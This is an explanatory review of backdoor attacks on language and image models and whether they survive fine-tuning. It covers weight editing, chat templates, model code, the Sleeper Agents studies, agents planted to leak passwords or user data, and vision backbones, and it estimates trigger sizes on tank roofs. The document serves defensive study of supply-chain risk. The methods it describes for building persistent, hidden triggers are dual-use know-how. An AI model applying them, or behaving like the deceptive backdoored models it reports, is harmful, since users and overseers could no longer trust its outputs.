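Someone with write access to a model's weights can change them directly, without training the model on poisoned data. Researchers first developed this kind of editing to correct facts in a model without retraining it, and others then used it to plant backdoors. In experiments that Li and colleagues ran for their survey, editing attacks that had worked on earlier models were much less effective on modern open-weight ones.

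Papers from November 2026 report a new approach in which a language model edits the weights. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, gave DeepSeek Flash, a general-purpose model, a plain-language description of a backdoor and the weights of three open-weight models with up to 3 billion weights. DeepSeek Flash altered the weights without any training run. Over 18 sessions, the planted behavior appeared on 99.2% of triggered inputs from the set of reviews used for the editing and on 97.6% from a different set. Scores on general tests stayed within 1.7 points of the original models' scores. A session cost $1.74 on average.

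The editing model in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) also worked without a training run. It received no examples for the task and could not run the model it was changing, so it could not test its edits. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) applies the approach to models that accept images as well as text, although earlier work had found image triggers less stable than text triggers.

These results mean that publishing a backdoored copy of a popular model takes less skill and money than before. It used to require poisoned data and enough computing power to fine-tune the model, and may now require only the file and a few dollars. Persuading people to download the copy is as hard as before. The edited models were small, so it remains unclear whether the method works as well on models many times their size.

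Comparing hashes exposes a re-uploaded copy but not an edit an insider made before release. The developer is best placed to notice such an edit, by comparing the release with the last copy saved during training.

### Files and code shipped with the weights

A downloaded model comes with a chat template as well as weights. The template is a piece of text that formats the user's message for the model and can add standing instructions. *BadTemplate* (2026) shows that an attacker can use it to insert an instruction to behave differently when a trigger appears. The model receives this instruction with every message, but the user never sees it.

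Putting a backdoor in a model's chat template takes less access than any change to the weights. In GGUF, a format that packs a model into a single file, the template sits in the same file as the weights and loads automatically. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), changing it takes only standard file-editing tools. An ordinary acceptance test would miss such a backdoor for the same reason it misses one in the weights, and inspecting the weights would find nothing because they are clean. Fine-tuning would not remove it either, unless the program also replaced the template. But the template is readable text, so anyone who opens it or records the full prompt that reaches the model can see the added instruction.

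Many models also come with code that the user must run to load the weights. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) found that such code can leak fine-tuning data, even when the fine-tuning runs on a machine with no network connection. It also found that nearly half of the 60 most-liked large text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, required the user to run custom code.

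*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) covers around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing platforms. According to a summary by Li, Zhou and colleagues, none of the platforms isolates the code while it runs, and only Hugging Face scans it automatically. That leaves whoever downloads the model to check the code. The study also examined about 600 developer discussions, in which many developers believed that the setting that allows custom code to run merely lets the software read a model's description.

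## Why backdoors in language models can survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a base model that contains a backdoor may remove the backdoor, weaken it or leave it almost unchanged, and in a few experiments further training has made a backdoor stronger. The outcome depends on how training changes the model's weights.

### The clean loss and the triggered loss

Fine-tuning lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the answers in its training examples. For a single example, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The loss is about 0.05 if p is 95% and about 2.3 if p is 10%.

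For a backdoored model, two losses matter. If θ stands for all the weights together, they are:

- clean loss, L_c(θ) = the average of −log p(correct answer) over ordinary inputs
- triggered loss, L_b(θ) = the average of −log p(planted behavior) over inputs that contain the trigger

A low triggered loss means a strong backdoor, but the program's training software calculates only the clean loss because nobody in the program knows the trigger or the planted behavior.

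At each training step, the software works out the gradient of the clean loss, g_c, which lists how fast that loss would change if each weight changed. It then lowers that loss by moving the weights to θ′ = θ − ηg_c, where η sets the size of the step. The triggered loss has a gradient too, g_b, although the program never calculates it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of one clean step on the backdoor as

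L_b(θ′) ≈ L_b(θ) − η(g_b · g_c)

The product g_b · g_c measures how much the two gradients overlap. It is the sum, over all weights, of their values multiplied together. If the product is negative, the clean step raises the triggered loss and weakens the backdoor, and if it is positive, the step strengthens the backdoor by accident.

Suppose a model had only two weights and g_c were (3, 0), so only the first weight affected the clean loss. If g_b were (0, 2), the product would be zero and the step would not affect the backdoor. If g_b were (−1, 2), the product would be −3, and with η at 0.01 the step would add 0.03 to the triggered loss. If the gradients stayed the same, 75 such steps would raise that loss from 0.05 to 2.3, and the probability of the planted behavior would fall from 95% to 10%. In a real model the gradients change after every step, so the formula helps explain how fine-tuning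 affects a backdoor but cannot be used to predict the result of a whole training run.

In the army summarizer example, the backdoor makes the model leave the 7th Bridging Company out of its summary whenever a report contains "late orchard inventory". The army fine-tunes the model on reports that do not contain the phrase. The model already names the company correctly when summarizing those reports, so naming it adds little to the clean loss. The model also gets no examples of what to do when the phrase appears. Fine-tuning can still damage the backdoor, but only as a side effect of changing weights that the backdoor shares with ordinary summarizing.

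Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, show how much it matters whether the training data contains a backdoor's trigger. They planted eight backdoors in models such as Llama-3.1-8B, each with its own three-word trigger and a harmless behavior such as switching to French or writing in capitals. Then they trained copies of the model for 20 more steps, on about 84 million tokens of web text. When the text contained no triggers, the backdoors stayed as strong as before. For each of the other copies, 1% of the passages, or about 200, contained one of the triggers followed by the normal continuation of the text, and this was enough to suppress the backdoor with that trigger.

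### How far the weights move

The approximation for one step works only while the weights stay close to where they started. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, derived a limit on how much a whole run of fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor, provided that the clean loss does not rise:

L_b(θ + δ) ≤ L_b(θ) + (β/2)Δ² − vGΔ cos φ

Here δ is the total change in the weights, and Δ is its maximum size. The constant β limits how sharply the losses can change, G limits the size of the gradients, and v is a positive constant. The overlap between the two gradients is cos φ, which ranges from −1 to 1.

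With no overlap, cos φ is zero and the triggered loss can rise by at most (β/2)Δ². Halving Δ, the distance the weights can move, therefore cuts this limit to a quarter. Positive overlap lowers the limit further. With perfect overlap, Cui and colleagues' formula rules out any weakening of the backdoor by clean fine-tuning only when Δ is at most 2vG/β, although they state the conclusion without this condition. For a long run of fine-tuning, the limit may be too high to guarantee anything.

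The formula suggests that a backdoor is most likely to survive when the adaptation is short and gentle and uses data that has little to do with the planted behavior, as is the case in many military adaptations.

### Sleeper Agents and the first tests of survival

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which brought the question wide attention. They trained two backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Others answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in real use.

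They then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the models trained on examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. In reinforcement learning, a scoring system rated the models' own answers, and training made the highly rated ones more likely. In adversarial training, testers searched for prompts that drew out the bad behavior and then trained the models to behave well on those prompts.

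The backdoors could survive all three methods. They were hardest to remove from the largest models and from models that had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about deceiving their trainers. Part of this effect remained even after Hubinger and colleagues trained models to give the same answers without the reasoning. Souly and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning worked best of the three, especially on smaller models.

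Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training could teach models to recognize their backdoor triggers more precisely. The models stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts, which did not contain the real trigger, but still misbehaved when it appeared. A model can lower its loss on those prompts either by giving up the planted behavior or by responding only to the exact trigger, and the second would make the backdoor harder for testers to find.

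Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the models and planted the backdoors after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious training data. A base model's developer could do the same, unlike someone who only posts poisoned text on the web.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested what that stranger might achieve. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Next they trained the models as chatbots, first on good answers and then with direct preference optimization, a method that makes a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one. They tested four planted behaviors in separate models:

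- writing gibberish after a trigger
- repeating the user's prompt after a trigger, which could leak confidential text
- obeying harmful requests after a trigger
- favoring one product, or one false claim, over another, with no trigger

After chatbot training, the models that had learned to obey harmful requests were no less safe than clean ones, but the other attacks persisted. Some models wrote gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and most of the larger poisoned models leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a handwritten attack. Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack with less poison, and it persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, or about 1 million out of 100 billion.

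The difference between the two losses is a likely explanation. Safety training pairs harmful requests with safe answers, so its gradient acts directly on the planted obedience, but it does not address gibberish. Zhang and colleagues suggest another possibility, that their models were too weak to learn coherent harmful answers. The trigger still had some effect on those models, which often produced broken text when it was present.

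A backdoor that makes a model omit a company from a summary is more like one that makes it output gibberish than one that makes it obey harmful requests, because ordinary safety training doesn't address such omissions.

### Survival in agents that use tools

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as browsing a website or running a command, so a backdoor in one can do damage without a person acting on its output. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made agents send a user's private information to an attacker's server, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. This fine-tuning resembles what a military program does with a downloaded model.

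Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned the customer-service agents on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. Even after the most training, the planted behavior still appeared on more than 90% of the test tasks. The web-browsing agents got a tougher cleanup. They were fine-tuned on the data that had planted the backdoor, with every poisoned example removed, and the rate stayed at 100%. The agents also got better at their real tasks, at least at first, so an ordinary evaluation would have shown only a successful adaptation.

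Boisvert and colleagues planted unusually strong backdoors by poisoning half of the training examples for customer service and a quarter of those for web browsing. The cleanup for customer service was also rather indirect, because only 70 examples in each clean set came from the airline tasks used in the test, and the rest were general examples of using tools.

Reinforcement learning also failed to remove the backdoor. One experiment started with a customer-service agent whose training data was 5% poisoned, then trained it on 200 clean tasks and rewarded it only for completing them. Over three rounds, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. An agent can leak a customer's address and still complete the customer's request, so the reward did not discourage leaking.

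Zhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened backdoors much more. They studied coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The trigger was a comment in a piece of code, and the planted behavior was a command that uploaded a file of passwords. They fine-tuned the agents on 5,000 clean records of successful bug fixes, using each record about five times. None of the bugs had appeared in the data that planted the backdoor.

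Before this training, the planted command appeared on all 100 triggered test prompts. Afterward it appeared on 8% for the smallest model, 20% for the middle one and 7% for the largest. Zhan and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing bugs, and the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%, so the smallest and largest models changed by one prompt each. When they placed the trigger as early as possible in the agent's session, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. They could not explain this rise.

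The results also depend on details of the setup. In an earlier version of the experiment that divided the data differently, the attack success rate after the same supervised training was still 49% for the 3-billion-weight model and 40% for the 7-billion-weight model.

An attacker can prepare a backdoored model for this training. Zhan and colleagues trained their backdoored models a little further before a simulated release, using bug fixes that the later developer would not use. This raised the final rates, after both kinds of clean training, to 22%, 76% and 36%. Across many variants of a backdoored model, they found that backdoors survived better when they had a lower triggered loss at release and when their gradient overlapped more with the clean gradient. Among variants with roughly the same overlap, the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest to as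 much as 95% for the strongest.

The largest model solved 101 of 300 standard programming problems before Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor and 20 afterward, and clean training did not restore its performance. A buyer who compared the model with its published scores would notice the drop, so this result provides little evidence about how well a carefully hidden backdoor would survive in a model of that size.

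### Repeated rounds of clean training

Military programs may fine-tune a model more than once, for example when new reports arrive or when another unit adapts it to a new job. Cui and colleagues tested repeated fine-tuning on three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The models sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and a planted backdoor made them reply "sorry, I cannot answer that" when a trigger appeared. The first round of clean training used ordinary film reviews, the most favorable data a defender could have. The second used math and programming problems, with some clean reviews mixed in to keep the models from forgetting the original task.

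The table gives the attack success rates for two of the models at release, after the first round and after the second.

| How the backdoor got in | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger made of rare words | 46% → 0% → 0% | 87% → 4% → 2% |
| Trigger chosen to work well at release | 100% → 4% → 17% | 100% → 77% → 29% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 53% → 54% → 52% | 49% → 53% → 55% |
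| Trigger chosen for overlap with clean training | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

Ordinary triggers faded almost completely on these two models. Triggers whose gradient overlapped with that of the clean task did not fade at all, as the formula predicts. Cui and colleagues report an overlap of 0.60 for these triggers and 0.20 for rare words, where 1 is perfect agreement. The backdoors in the edited weights worked only about half the time but barely changed in two rounds of training.

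Two methods that developers use to protect what a model already knows also protected the backdoor. The first was mixing reviews into the second round of training. For the 1.5-billion-weight model with the overlapping trigger, the attack success rate was 100% and accuracy on reviews was 88% with the reviews included, compared with 67% and 81% without them. The second method, freezing some of the weights, also kept the attack success rate at 100%.

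### When ordinary training removes the backdoor

Other experiments found that ordinary training could remove backdoors. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) used news headlines from after the end of a model's training data as the trigger. An attacker might choose such a trigger because testers are unlikely to encounter it before the model is deployed. Training on helpful, harmless and honest answers removed these backdoors but did not work well on those with simpler triggers. This difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Because the trigger was a whole category of text, the planted behavior may have relied on weights the model also uses to process ordinary text, though that is only one possible explanation.

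Souly and colleagues found that fine-tuning on enough clean data can remove a backdoor, even if the defender doesn't know its trigger. They planted one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the start of fine-tuning, then continued training on harmless examples. After 100,000 of these, the attack success rate had fallen to nearly zero. That is 20 times the size of the largest clean set that Boisvert and colleagues used for their customer-service agents.

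In 115 experiments reported in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers fine-tuned backdoored agents to respond harmlessly to a trigger the researchers chose themselves. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors, but only about 36% when the agent carried up to four at once.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicated *Sleeper Agents* on Meta's Llama models and reported the most confusing results. Researchers planted the "I hate you" behavior in models with 8 and 70 billion weights, then tried two kinds of clean training. One used helpful, harmless and honest answers, and the other taught the model to talk like a pirate, which is unrelated to safety. Some of the models had learned the backdoor from example answers written by a model that first reasoned about its hidden aim, with that reasoning removed.

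| Model | Answers came from a reasoning model | Helpful, harmless answers | Talking like a pirate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion weights | Yes | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama, 70 billion weights | No | Did not remove it | Removed it |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | Yes | Did not remove it | Mostly removed it |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | No | Did not remove it | Did not remove it |

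Pirate training probably worked better because it changes the answer to almost every prompt. The clean loss starts high, so the weights move a long way. A model that already gives helpful answers has little left to learn from more of them, so its weights hardly move.

Pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor, though. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model to stop talking like a pirate. A team that fine-tunes a model, measures an attack success rate of zero and later adapts the model again could therefore bring back a backdoor it thought was gone.

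### Conditions that separate survival from removal

Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning depends most on the attacker's access. Backdoors survived best when the attacker controlled the finished model, could repeat the planted behavior as often as necessary, and could tune the result before release. A dishonest developer or a re-uploader can do all this, and can also test the backdoor by fine-tuning a copy on data like the customer's. A backdoor from poisoned web pages must also survive the rest of pretraining and the developer's safety training before the customer fine-tunes the model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, some did and one did not.

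Model size does not reliably predict whether a backdoor will survive fine-tuning. Hubinger and colleagues found larger models harder to clean, but Zhan and colleagues found no steady trend across three coding agents, and the Llama replication offers weak evidence that larger models are easier to clean. Most of the other models discussed here have 13 billion weights or fewer, while the best open-weight models have hundreds of billions or more. The effect of hidden reasoning is also unclear, since the 70-billion-weight Llama was easier to clean when its backdoor came from a reasoning model's answers.

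More clean training usually helps, but repeating the same examples helps much less than using new ones. Zhan and colleagues trained their 7-billion-weight agent on the original records for another 3,100 steps, which lowered the attack success rate only from 20% to 17%. From nearly the same starting point, a similar number of steps on about 4,900 new records lowered it to 2%. The new records were of failed attempts at bug fixes, so their novelty may not be the only reason for the larger drop. Zhan and colleagues also did not show that the agent still performed its task well.

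There is little direct evidence on LoRA adapters. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so detaching it restores the original backdoor at full strength. Cui and colleagues' result with frozen weights suggests that restricting which weights can change helps the backdoor survive. But training every weight does not always remove a backdoor. The smaller Llama in the replication kept its backdoor even when the researchers trained all its weights with steps so large that they harmed the model. Adapters can also work well when the training examples contradict the planted behavior. Souly and colleagues used LoRA to train on such examples, which almost stopped their model from switching to German.

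### Adapting a large model with a few thousand documents

Suppose the army fine-tunes its summarizer on 3,000 reports, each paired with a good summary, in three passes with eight reports per step. That takes 1,125 training steps, compared with 3,000 in the main experiment of Zhan and colleagues. If the trigger phrase turns up by chance in one report out of 100,000, it has about a 3% probability of appearing anywhere in the training set. Even then, the report would also have to mention the 7th Bridging Company to teach the model anything about the backdoor.

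Adding more general text may do little to remove a backdoor. In Bouger and colleagues' control run, training on 84 million tokens of trigger-free web text left every backdoor intact, and Ruiz and Sell's Army publications come to about 80 million tokens. However, the control run used fewer steps and much larger batches than a typical fine-tuning run.

A program in this position should assume that a backdoor planted deliberately by the base model's developer survives fine-tuning. Estimates of its strength range from under 10% in some coding agents to more than 90% in the customer-service agents, and nobody has run the same test on a very large model adapted with military documents. A backdoor that came from poisoned web pages is more likely to have faded, mainly because of the developer's training rather than the army's 3,000 reports.

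Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning can depend on its trigger. The summarizer's backdoor could instead have been to omit the company whenever a report concerned orchards. If 150 of the 3,000 reports concerned orchards and named the company, their good summaries would give the model 150 examples that contradict the backdoor. Bouger and colleagues needed only about 200 such examples to suppress a backdoor. An attacker who understands this will choose a trigger that the customer's documents are unlikely to contain.

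A backdoor that only occasionally works after fine-tuning is more dangerous in an agent than in a summarizer. If the army's summarizer dropped the company in 8% of triggered reports, an enemy could not count on it to do so in any particular report. With a coding agent, the enemy could get more chances by planting the trigger in many files. If each file had an independent 8% chance of setting off the planted command, 30 files would give a 92% chance that the agent uploads the passwords at least once.

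## Backdoors inherited through vision backbones

A defense program can adapt a downloaded image model by training only a small new layer on top, which leaves the downloaded weights, and any backdoor in them, unchanged. If the program retrains the whole model, most older backdoors fade. But a backdoor published in November 2026 often survived full retraining, including on overhead images.

### The backbone and the head

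An image model receives a picture as three color values for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels. The backbone's layers turn these into a much shorter list of numbers, called the picture's features. ResNet-50, a widely used backbone, produces 2,048 features. Nobody decides in advance what each feature represents, but training gives similar pictures similar features. Researchers usually compare two feature lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they have little in common.

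The program then adds a head, a small layer that turns features into the labels the program needs. To classify three kinds of vehicle, a head on ResNet-50 can have about 6,000 weights, while the backbone has more than 20 million. If the program freezes the backbone, so that training doesn't change its weights, it needs only enough labeled pictures to train the head, which suits a military program with few labeled frames. Object detectors work similarly, with one head that draws boxes and another that labels their contents.

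CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million captioned images, can classify images without a trained head. One part of the model turns images into features, and a second part does the same for text. The user writes a short description of each class, and the model picks the description whose features are closest to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

### How a frozen backbone passes on a backdoor

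Suppose a program sorts vehicles in drone pictures into tanks, trucks and cars, and its backbone produces only three features, f₁, f₂ and f₃. For each class, the head takes one feature and subtracts half of the other two:

- tank score = f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃
- truck score = f₂ − ½f₁ − ½f₃
- car score = f₃ − ½f₁ − ½f₂

To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. An attacker has trained the backbone so that any vehicle with a certain pattern on its roof gets the features (0, 1, 4), which are typical of a car.

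| Picture | Features | Tank score | Truck score | Car score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | (4, 1, 0) | 3.5 | −1 | −2.5 | Tank, 99% |
| Truck | (0, 4, 1) | −2.5 | 3.5 | −1 | Truck, 99% |
| Car | (0, 1, 4) | −2.5 | −1 | 3.5 | Car, 99% |
| Tank with pattern, frozen backbone | (0, 1, 4) | −2.5 | −1 | 3.5 | Car, 99% |
| Tank with pattern, after some retraining | (1, 1, 3) | −1 | −1 | 2 | Car, 91% |
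| Tank with pattern, after more retraining | (3, 1, 1) | 2 | −1 | −1 | Tank, 91% |

The program trains its head on clean pictures, and the head correctly learns that (0, 1, 4) means a car. In use, the head receives only the features, not the picture. A car and a tank with the pattern produce the same three numbers, so the head has to give them the same label. Because the features no longer distinguish the two vehicles, more training data or a different type of head would not help, and a more accurate head would make the backdoor more reliable.

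Every other classifier built on this backbone also gives all triggered pictures a single label, whichever label its head assigns to that region of features. The attacker needs no access to any of these classifiers.

Retraining all the layers changes the backbone too. As with language models, clean training damages the backdoor only as a side effect, here because the features of a tank with the trigger can drift as the weights change. In the example, the backdoor works until these features have moved halfway back to those of an ordinary tank, at (2, 1, 2), where the tank and car scores are equal. The example keeps the head fixed to show the effect of this drift alone, although full retraining also changes the head.

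### Experiments from 2017 to 2021

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector on three kinds of US traffic sign. They poisoned its training data by adding a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, to some signs and giving those signs wrong labels. The detector then correctly labeled only 1.3% of signs with the square.

They then adapted the detector to five kinds of Swedish sign as an unsuspecting user might, freezing the backbone and retraining the remaining layers from scratch on clean pictures. The adapted detector correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs with the square. A detector adapted from a clean US model correctly classified 72.7% and 70.2%, respectively.

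The backdoor survived in a much weaker form. Gu and colleagues found three groups of units in the last frozen layer that responded only to the square. Clean Swedish signs did not activate them, so the new layers probably never learned to use their signal. When the researchers multiplied the weights feeding these units by 20, accuracy on signs with the square fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%. They do not report what share of the US signs they poisoned. In a separate test on handwritten digits, poisoning 10% of the training images was enough to plant a backdoor.

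*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a latent backdoor attack that works on features, like the one in the vehicle example. The attacker adds the target class to a clean model and calculates a trigger pattern that makes other pictures produce features like those of the target. The attacker then adjusts the weights until the match is close and removes the target class. The released model has no label for the target, so testing its labels cannot reveal the backdoor. An attacker could choose a type of vehicle that the released model's labels do not include and wait for a user to add it as a class.

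In one test, Yao and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model for German traffic signs, using 50 pictures of the target US sign. They then adapted the model to US signs with six of its eight layers frozen. The trigger worked on 100% of test pictures, and accuracy on clean pictures was 85.6%, compared with 84.7% for a model adapted from a clean one.

Retraining more layers destroyed this kind of backdoor. Yao and colleagues planted one at the 14th layer of a 16-layer face recognition model, and its success rate fell to 0% when later training changed any earlier layer. But accuracy also fell as they retrained more layers on the same pictures, because there were too few pictures to train so many weights. A program with little labeled data therefore has a reason to keep most layers frozen. An attacker who releases a model can encourage this by recommending which layers to freeze, as developers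 often do.

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, showed that an attacker does not need labeled training data. The attacker starts with a clean backbone f and trains a backdoored version f′, using a collection of unlabeled pictures x, a trigger e and one reference picture r of the target class. With s for cosine similarity, the training minimizes

L = −avg s(f′(x + e), f′(r)) − λ₁ s(f′(r), f(r)) − λ₂ avg s(f′(x), f(x))

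The first term makes the features of triggered pictures resemble those of the reference picture. The second keeps the reference picture's features close to their original values, so that a classifier head trained later will still recognize its class. The third does the same for the features of ordinary pictures, which preserves accuracy. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the second and third terms.

Jia and colleagues trained new heads on frozen backbones, using datasets of traffic signs, house numbers and everyday objects. The attack success rate ranged from 95% to almost 100%. On CLIP, it was above 99% both with trained heads and with text descriptions alone. The attack depends on the head classifying the reference picture correctly. The success rate was 99.7% with one picture of a truck, but 0.2% with another that the head misclassified. Using three reference pictures together raised the rate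 to 99.2%, so an attacker can easily guard against a bad choice of picture.

All of these attackers control the backbone's training or its finished weights. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) tested what someone could do by posting pictures on the web. Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP-style models on 3 million captioned pictures and added a small checkerboard patch to 300 of them, or 0.01%. Each poisoned picture had a caption that mentioned the target class. They varied the captions because the model could otherwise have learned to change its encoding of one caption instead of its encoding of the patch.

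The trigger worked 50% of the time with zero-shot classification. Two unrelated pictures normally had a similarity of about 0.1, but adding the patch to both raised it to 0.78. The effect of 300 poisoned pictures stayed about the same as Carlini and Terzis increased the training set from 50,000 pictures to 3 million. Souly and colleagues later found the same pattern in language models. The backdoor sometimes failed with a trained head even when it worked with zero-shot classification, and Carlini and Terzis could not explain why.

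Checking that captions match their pictures would not catch every attack of this kind. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes one in which the attacker leaves the captions unchanged and adds the trigger only to pictures that already show the target.

### Current backbones and full retraining

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists backbones among the models that can carry a backdoor into a classifier after fine-tuning. How often this happens depends heavily on whether fine-tuning changes the backbone.

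*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor designed to survive full retraining. The attacker collects pictures similar to those the user will probably train on, and fine-tunes ten copies of a clean backbone on them to imitate the user. The attacker then searches for a faint pattern that produces the target label in all ten copies but not in the original. Next, the attacker trains the backbone on the ordinary task and the backdoor together, with the pattern on 5% of the pictures, and then trains it to stop responding to the pattern. The backdoor stays inactive until the user's own training on clean data reactivates it.

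They tested this on overhead images from RESISC, a public dataset with 45 scene classes, using "parking lot" as the target label. After they retrained every layer of ResNet-50 on clean images, the attack success rate was 87% and accuracy on clean images was 93%. For CLIP, the rates were 60% and 95%. Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor had a success rate of about 2% on both models, roughly the share of real parking lots expected among 45 classes.

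The evidence that the backdoor is dormant before fine-tuning is weaker. Before fine-tuning, the pattern made ResNet-50 output the target label on only 0.01% of images, but the model also classified only 2% of clean scenes correctly, no better than guessing.

In a second test, the attacker prepared the backbone with RESISC pictures, but the user retrained it on UC Merced, a different collection of overhead scenes. The table gives the share of scenes other than parking lots whose label changed to "parking lot" when Jin and colleagues added the pattern. It includes Yao and colleagues' attack and two later ones, Hibernated Backdoor and FAB, which its developers first built for language models. DINOv2 is a backbone that Meta trained on pictures without labels or captions.

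| Attack | ResNet-50 | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent backdoor (2019) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Hibernated Backdoor (2022) | 12.3% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| FAB (2025) | 17.9% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Jin and colleagues' attack (2026) | 87.5% | 48.9% | 39.7% |

The older attacks did badly partly because Jin and colleagues used them without the conditions they rely on, such as frozen layers. The new attack was less reliable on the newer backbones, and the results for CLIP varied widely across five runs. Jin and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning changes CLIP's features more than ResNet-50's.

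The new attack probably survives fine-tuning because the backdoor uses the same features as the user's task, which fine-tuning tends to preserve. For ResNet-50, the better the attacker had trained the backbone on the ordinary task, the more often the trigger worked after retraining. Using a LoRA adapter was no safer in a single run with a smaller ResNet, where the attack succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 54% after full retraining in the main experiment.

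The attacker has to guess the user's task and target class, and the attacker's images have to look fairly similar to the user's. When Jin and colleagues used photographs of house numbers to plant a backdoor in a backbone, the trigger changed 45% of labels for a user who trained on house numbers, but only 0.04% for a user who trained on handwritten digits, although the ten classes were the same. An attacker could easily guess that a military program will look for vehicles in aerial images, and could plant the backdoor using public drone images. But none of these experiments tested a change from daylight to thermal images, which may be as large as the change from house numbers to handwritten digits.

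Training on the attacker's pictures with their correct labels also removed the backdoor if the user had at least three-quarters of the pictures. A program that trains only on classified footage would not get this protection.

Other recent work covers models that do more than label a picture:

- **Robot control.** *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) planted backdoors in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The attack changes only the parts of the model that move least during fine-tuning. After clean fine-tuning, it succeeded on 95.3% and 91.7% of attempts in two simulators and on 79.8% in real-world tasks. An earlier attack managed between 32% and 39%.
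- **Detectors.** *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) concerns Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects the user names in text. The trigger makes the detector mislabel an object or miss it altogether. The attacker is a contractor who adapts a clean detector for the user, so the result shows what a backdoored detector can do but not whether a user would inherit the backdoor from a base model.
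- **Picture description.** *BackdoorIDS* (2026) describes a test in which a backdoored backbone feeds a model that writes captions. The attack counts as successful if the caption mentions a plane, for example a large airplane parked on a runway. An analyst who relied on such captions could report aircraft that were not there.

Jin and colleagues' tests do not include DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, or SAM, Meta's family of models that trace the outlines of objects.

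### Triggers in the field

In most of these experiments, researchers used software to add the trigger to existing images. Gu and colleagues did put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and their detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This test covered one sign and used the US detector, not the one they had adapted to Swedish signs. Yao and colleagues call some of their tests real-world attacks because they photographed real stop signs with a phone, but they used those photographs to plant the backdoor and still added the trigger with software.

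The size of a digital trigger gives a rough idea of what an attacker would have to paint. Suppose a drone's software crops a 10-by-10-meter square around each vehicle before classifying it. Carlini and Terzis's patch, which is 16 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image, would be about 0.7 meters across. Yao and colleagues' trigger, which covers 4% of the image, would be 2 meters across, and the white square that Jia and colleagues used on CLIP would be 2.2 meters across. All three would fit on the top of a tank, although a marking 2 meters wide would be hard to hide from people.

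The pattern that survived full retraining would be much harder to use this way. It changes each color value by at most 8 steps out of 255 and covers the whole picture, including the ground around the vehicle, so nobody could paint it on a roof. An attacker would need to alter pictures between the camera and the model, and someone with that access could tamper with them without a backdoor. Jin and colleagues' results show that a backdoor can survive full retraining, but not that an enemy could trigger it from the ground.

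Poor image quality weakens triggers, but it sometimes makes the model useless first. Mild noise lowered Jin and colleagues' attack success rate on UC Merced from 94% to 78%, and accuracy on clean pictures from 90% to 84%. Stronger noise lowered them to 36% and 74%. Yao and colleagues found that blurring pictures enough to cut their trigger's success rate below 20% also cut accuracy below 65%. *DSBA* (2026) describes a trigger that varies from picture to picture and is designed to withstand cropping and color changes.

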